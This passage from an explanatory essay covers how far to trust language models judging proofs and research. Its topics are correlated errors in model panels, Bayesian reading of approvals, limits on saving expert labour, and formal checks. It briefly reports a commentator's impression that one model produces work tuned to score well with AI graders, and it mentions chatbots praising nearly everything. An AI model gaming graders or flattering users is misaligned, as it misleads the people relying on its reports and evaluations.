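In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do, they might say that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and deny that it is smaller. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. The answers are consistent, and no one can distinguish them from correct agreement by looking at the verdicts alone.

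On the four datasets where the researchers could build such pairs, the test caught 71–98% of the false agreements in text answers. Most of that success depended on the models' habit of saying yes, and the test caught 30–78% after the researchers adjusted for it. A model that rarely contradicts itself may make fewer errors, but the test will miss nearly all of the errors that the model does make.

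To test a lemma that says certain functions are bounded, the user could ask two models to judge both the lemma, "Every function that meets these conditions is bounded", and its negation, "Some function that meets these conditions is unbounded". Each model judges each claim in a new session, which makes four sessions. If both models accept both claims, their approval of the lemma is no evidence that it is true. If both accept the lemma and reject its negation, the lemma has passed the test but could still be false.

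The claims have to be exact opposites. A model that accepts both "The lemma is true" and "The proof of the lemma contains an error" may be right, because a true lemma can have a faulty proof.

### Nine judges and about two votes

A user might hope to avoid the errors two models share by asking nine. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

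For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.391. The effect of this on a panel follows from how averaging reduces random error. If $k$ votes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$, their mean has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}\right).$$

The mean of $n$ independent votes has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

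$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

Nine judges therefore reduced random error about as much as two independent ones would. At the same average correlation, two judges are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes and five to 1.95. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The formula accounts for the judges' independence but not their accuracy, so it doesn't mean that any two of the nine could replace the panel.

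All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority answer was correct only 63.1% of the time, so agreement was informative. But 29 of the unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong, whereas Kohli estimates that the error rate would have been only about 0.02% if nine judges of this quality had been independent.

Part of the overlap comes from ambiguous sentences, which people also disagree about. Kohli deliberately included many of these, and a judge that disagrees with the human majority on one isn't necessarily wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

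Using different families didn't solve the problem here either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), followed by GPT-4o and Claude (0.588). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and reduced the panel to 1.94 votes. Kohli also repeated the test on other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct |
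|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel every time. A user can't simply use the best judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. Some of these judges, such as GPT-4o, are much less capable than current models.

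Manrique and colleagues found the same thing in Colombian law. A majority vote of their 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. But the models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so the paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Voting is reasonable when you don't know which models are good, though several weak models can outvote a strong one.

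They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if fifteen models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models from 21 providers, shows that if all the models get a share $\beta$ of the questions wrong, no method of voting or of choosing which model to trust can be right on more than $1-\beta$ of them. Estimates of $\beta$ based on the average correlation between pairs of models can be too low, particularly for large panels. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

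### How models can disagree often and still share errors

These results may surprise people who have asked several chatbots the same question, because the answers often differ. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) had five models rate recent claims on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". Users had submitted the claims to Lenz, a fact-checking company. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. On 63% of the 997 claims, the models were not unanimous.

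The study's first version, Jordanov's *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), reported disagreement on 67% of 1,000 claims, but it used older models and a four-label scale, so the lower figure in the later version doesn't show that models now agree more. Both versions were published by Lenz, a fact-checking company whose chief executive is Jordanov. Lenz benefits if people believe that one chatbot isn't enough, although it has released the verdicts on every claim.

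Many of the disagreements were small. Lenz reports how far apart the two most distant verdicts were on each claim:

| Largest gap between two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as "True" and "Mostly True" | 40% |
| Two or three steps | 20% |
| "True" and "False" | 3% |

Any two models gave the same verdict on 49–76% of the claims, depending on the pair. The study has no ground truth, so it can't show which verdicts were right, even when all five models agreed.

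Two models can disagree often even when their errors are correlated. The next table compares how two models that each accept 20% of false claims would judge 100 false claims when their errors are independent and when their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the false claim | 4 | 10 |
| Only one accepts it | 32 | 20 |
| Both reject it | 64 | 70 |

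With correlated errors, the models still disagree on a fifth of the claims, but they make the same mistake more than twice as often as independent models would. Detecting the correlation requires comparing the rate of shared mistakes with the rate expected from independent models with the same error rates, so a disagreement rate alone isn't enough.

Using more models or a finer rating scale also increases the number of disagreements, because unanimity breaks if one of five models dissents or chooses "Mostly True" instead of "True". The 15 models split between right and wrong on 67% of the Colombian questions, but those that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

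If the user's two models disagree about whether the proof is valid, at least one is wrong, and the user has a reason to look at the disputed step. If they agree, they may have made the same mistake, and the user can't detect it from the two verdicts alone.

### Choosing a second model

Choosing the second model that differs most from the first can make false agreement more likely, as the formula for false agreement shows. Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims, and the user has two candidates for the second model.

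| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the first | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different but weak | 30% | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| Similar but accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The similar model is the better choice here. Gorbett and colleagues observed this in real pairs of models. On one dataset, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On another, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of being different.

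The second model also has to recognize sound work, so false agreement can't be the only criterion. A model that rejects every proof never accepts a false one, so any pair that includes it has a false agreement rate of zero. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model's answers are used as the key for marking another's. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared errors as correct, and it underrated stronger models because it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak second model may likewise object to a correct step because it can't follow the argument.

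Accuracy also depends on the kind of work. In Song's experiment, Claude scored an F1 of 40.7% on code when it saw only the work, and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On technical tutorials the order reversed, with 24.5% for Claude and 40.7% for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to choose a model to check proofs by its reputation for programming.

A user who plans to rely on this check more than once can first test the candidate models on obscure proofs, some with known fatal errors and some that are sound. For each one, the user can record which flawed proofs it accepts, which of those the first model also accepts, and how many sound proofs it rejects. Ten or twenty proofs are too few to estimate a correlation, but they can expose a model that approves almost everything. If two candidates do about equally well, the one from a different family than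 the first model is the better choice.

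## How far a cold verdict should change a belief

Suppose the user with the proof has tested a few models, picked one, asked it a neutral question in a clean session, and received the answer that the proof is valid. How much more confident the user should be depends on how often such proofs are sound, how often this model approves sound ones, and how often it approves unsound ones.

The hit rate is the share of sound proofs that the model approves, and the false-approval rate is the share of unsound proofs that it approves. Statisticians would call the second a false-alarm rate, but that name could also describe how often the model reports errors in sound work. A doctor needs the same kind of numbers to interpret a positive medical test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates. It notes that most automated evaluations either treat a judge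 model's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb.

### Bayes' rule and the proof

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for amateur proofs written with a chatbot. Suppose 5% of such proofs are sound, and the fresh model approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. If $S$ means that the proof is sound and $+$ that the model approves it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved proof is sound:

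$$P(S \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(+ \mid S)\,P(S) + P(+ \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

Among 1,000 such proofs, 50 are sound and 950 are not. The model approves 40 of the sound proofs and 190 of the unsound ones, so only 40 of its 230 approvals (17%) go to sound proofs. It rejects the other 10 sound proofs and 760 unsound ones, so a rejected proof has a 10 in 770 chance (about 1.3%) of being sound.

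So the proof is still probably unsound, even though a model that is right 80% of the time approved it. The approval more than tripled the probability that the proof is sound, but unsound proofs are so common in this example that the model approves more of them than sound ones.

The same verdict means something quite different for other kinds of work:

| Share of such proofs that are sound | After an approval | After a rejection |
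|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The last row might suit a graduate student's homework, and the first an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture. People tend to choose too favourable a row for their own work. It helps to ask what share of proofs would hold up if they came from other people with the same training, working on the same kind of problem with the same chatbot.

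Counting the first model's 9 out of 10 as further evidence would count its praise twice, because the 5% already describes proofs that a chatbot praised at the end of a long conversation. The praise would be weak evidence anyway if the chatbot praises nearly everything. For example, if it praised 98% of sound proofs and 95% of unsound ones, its praise would raise a probability of 5% to just over 5%.

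When sound proofs are rare, the false-approval rate matters much more than the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% would increase the probability that an approved proof is sound from 17% to only 21%, while cutting the false-approval rate from 20% to 2% would increase it to 68%. A strict verifier, such as the one An and colleagues built for research proofs, can therefore be useful even if it rejects some sound proofs.

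A strict judge's rejections are weaker evidence, though. Suppose a hostile prompt makes the model approve only 30% of sound proofs and 5% of unsound ones. If a proof has a 5% chance of being sound, an approval raises that to 24%, but a rejection lowers it only to 3.7%, because the model would probably have rejected a sound proof too. A user who asks for brutal criticism and gets a rejection learns very little from the verdict and should look at the individual objections instead.

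### What a second approval adds

Repeated verdicts are easier to handle with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Each verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the model gives that verdict to sound proofs divided by the rate for unsound ones. The first approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 19, which is the same 17% as before.

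If a second approval were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. "Independent" here means that, among unsound proofs, those that fooled the first judge are no more likely than the rest to fool the second.

A second verdict from the same model in another new session is far from independent of the first. Suppose that when the model rechecks proofs it has already approved once, it approves 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a second approval raises the probability that the proof is sound from 17% to only 19%. A different company's model would probably fall between this case and full independence, since different models' errors also overlap. The middle row of the next table assumes that each model errs on 20% of sound proofs and 20% of unsound ones,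 with a correlation of 0.36 between the two models' errors.

| Who gives the second approval | Approves again if sound | Approves again if unsound | Probability that the proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Another company's model | 87% | 49% | 27% |
| The same model, in a new session | 95% | 85% | 19% |

When the same model checks the proof again, a different verdict is more informative than a repeated one. If the second session rejects the proof, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.15, and the probability that the proof is correct drops from 17% to 6.6%. So asking again is somewhat useful, mainly because the second session might reject the proof.

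### Finding the two rates

Testing a model on proofs with known flaws gives only a rough estimate of its false-approval rate. If the model approves 2 of 10 flawed proofs, the estimate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. With a hit rate of 80%, the probability that an approved proof is sound could be anywhere from 7% to 63%.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough here, because it doesn't show which way the judge errs. When all nine models in Kohli's panel got a sentence pair wrong, 51% of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction that wasn't there, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. A proof checker with a given accuracy could lean towards approval or rejection, and the user would have to interpret its verdicts differently in each case.

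The test proofs also need labels that don't come from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which argues for using fixed checks alongside model judges, lacked such labels for most of its data. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the paper's agreement figures therefore measure how well one model agrees with another from the same family.

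The rates can also depend on who wrote the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appears skilled at producing work that another AI would grade well. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if he's right, a false-approval rate measured on students' flawed proofs will be too low for Astra's, because the students weren't writing for an AI grader.

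### Whether models can judge research

The 80% and 20% in the example depend on the model being able to tell good work from bad, which current models can barely do for some kinds of judgement.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

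To keep only clear cases, the benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. The team also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

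Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and all the other models scored within that range. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at the time on other kinds of work. With so few pairs, the scores don't show which models are better judges. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

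A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, as Fable 5 does in the example, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the user had no idea which proposal was better, Fable 5's choice would justify 60% confidence in that proposal. A researcher's choice would justify 77% confidence, because its likelihood ratio is about 3.3.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against their instructions. Removing that question improved their results by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions. Fable 5 also improved with more thinking, from 48% at the lowest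 effort setting to 60% at the highest.

The human agreement figure is approximate because often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

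A deeper problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the "right" answer is one researcher's confident opinion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A model that disagrees with the label might therefore be right. Still, a good judge should agree with people more than 60% of the time on pairs they found unusually clear.

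*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations, rather than by opinion, and tests whether models can predict the ranking. The models did this poorly as well, though they were older ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and citations partly measure fashion.

### Where models judge better

These results concern judgements of how promising research is before anyone has done it. The studies described earlier suggest that models are much better at judging whether something is correct, such as whether each step of a proof follows. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, ratings in a new context separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, and mathematicians agreed with all 17 approvals by An and colleagues' verifier.

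Even within research taste, the kind of question matters. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at judging AI experiments whose results are easy to verify, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. This fits the pattern in *TASTE*. One plausible reason is that a company can train a model on a million questions that a program can mark, but has no similar supply of settled answers about which research directions were worthwhile.

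Other results fall between these extremes. *IDEAlign* (2026) tested how well automatic methods could judge whether two ideas were alike, using material from education. A model judge did 11–18% better than the other methods but fell short of the experts, so the paper recommends it as a first filter, not as a replacement for human review.

Claims that a model judges "as well as a human" can be misleading, because researchers often merge several people's ratings into one label and measure the model against that. If three people rate a code summary 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 and the merged label is 5, a model that answers 5 matches the label perfectly, even though the three people disagree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that in software engineering, merged labels often make model judges appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree among themselves.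 People disagree on ratings like the user's "9 out of 10".

### How much expert work a judge can save

It seems sensible to combine a cheap but biased model judge with accurate but expensive experts. A company that wants to know how often its new model is right could have the judge mark 10,000 answers, have experts mark 100 of the same kind, and use the experts' marks to correct for the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert marking this can save.

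Let $\tilde{s}$ be 1 if the judge marks an answer as right and 0 if not, and let $s$ be the same for the expert. The judge alone marks $N$ answers, and both mark another $n$. The corrected estimate of the share of right answers is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

For example, suppose the judge accepts 70% of the 10,000 answers, and on the 100 shared ones it accepts 72 while the experts accept 60. The judge's acceptance rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58%. This method removes the bias on average, but the 12-point correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 answers, and having the judge mark another million wouldn't make it more certain.

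How much the judge helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its marks and the experts'. Even the best way of weighting the two sources can make $n$ expert marks do the work of at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert marks. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat this limit when the answers are a random sample and each mark is simply right or wrong. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the new model answers correctly (and at least half the time), then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. In that case 100 expert marks can do the work of 200 at most, however many answers the judge marks.

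For example, suppose the new model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The judge agrees with the experts on 90 answers, but half of its 20 rejections are mistakes. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 expert marks combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 180 expert marks alone. As the new model improves, it makes fewer errors, so if the judge doesn't improve too, a growing share of its rejections will be of correct answers.

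A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee even that much. A judge that ignored the answers and accepted nine out of ten at random would agree with the experts on 82% of this model's answers and get the average exactly right, but its $\rho$ would be zero and it would save no expert work. For comparison, model judges agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies that many people cite in support of using models as judges.

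The best possible savings calculated on real data stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped a little. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it marks, the limit rises from two to four. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, so the savings could be larger in mathematics. The theorem also concerns averages over many answers, and it doesn't limit what a model can find in one particular proof. Someone has to establish the two rates with real answers, and asking more models to mark the test proofs can't replace that work.

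### Checks that don't rest on a model's opinion

Some checks so rarely pass something they should fail that one pass is stronger evidence than any number of model verdicts, but each check settles only part of an evaluative claim.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Whether the program gives the expected output in the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the expected output was right |
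| A proof assistant such as Lean | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the theorem the user meant |
| Looking up sources | Whether a cited theorem exists and applies, and whether a known paper already contains the result | Whether an earlier result exists that the search missed |
| An experiment | Whether a prediction held under the conditions tested | Whether another theory would have predicted the same thing |
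| An expert | Whether the question matters, and errors of a kind nobody thought to test for | Points on which experts disagree |

Fixed rules have some of these advantages even in subjects less exact than mathematics. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment and scored their answers with a program instead of a judge model. Running the program again on the same answers gives the same verdicts, and no model marks its own work or a competitor's. The rules can still be wrong, and the program then repeats the error every time.

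The weak point of a proof assistant is the translation into its language. Continuing the illustrative example, suppose Lean never accepts an invalid proof, but for 2% of the unsound proofs somebody formalizes an easier theorem by mistake and gets a certificate for that. Suppose also that half of the sound proofs get a certificate. A certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the probability from 5% to 57%. This is much stronger evidence than a model's approval, but nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement matches the theorem. Spending an hour comparing the two line by line would then help more than getting another opinion on the proof. Failing to get a certificate is much weaker evidence, since half of the sound proofs fail too, and it lowers the probability only from 5% to 2.6%.

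Experts have their own hit rates and false-approval rates, and their time is scarce, so a cold evaluation can help decide what they read. In the example, the fresh model reduces 1,000 proofs to 230, which include 40 of the 50 sound ones. An expert would have 77% fewer proofs to read but would never see the other 10 sound ones. That may suit a journal with too many submissions, but anyone who wrote one of those 10 would want a way to appeal.

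### Originality and importance

"Publishable" combines at least three claims: that the proof is valid, that the theorem is new, and that other mathematicians would care. All three have to be true, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{publishable}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{new} \mid \text{valid}) \times P(\text{important} \mid \text{valid and new}).$$

Suppose Lean and a careful comparison of the statements have raised the probability that the proof is valid to 95%. If half of such valid theorems are already known, and specialists would care about a fifth of the new ones, the proof has a 9.5% chance of being publishable. Further work on validity could raise that to at most 10%.

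Finding an earlier paper with the same theorem proves that the theorem isn't new, but a search that finds nothing only makes originality more likely. If the theorem had an even chance of being new, and the search would find an existing version 70% of the time, finding nothing raises the chance to 77%. Keyword searches usually miss earlier results because they are written in different terminology, and a specialist may recognize them.

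If a fresh model tells the user that nobody has tried an idea, that alone is not a reason to try it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests caution about treating originality as a sign of importance. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. People had probably left those ideas alone because they were weak, though the reviewers may also have preferred familiar ideas, and a few neglected ideas do turn out well.

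The user can't check a theorem's importance by running a program or looking up a source, and *TASTE* gives little reason to trust a model's opinion of it. The user needs to ask people who work on related problems. This check can come first because it doesn't require a finished proof. The user can send a specialist just the theorem's statement, in two or three lines, and ask what would follow if it were true.
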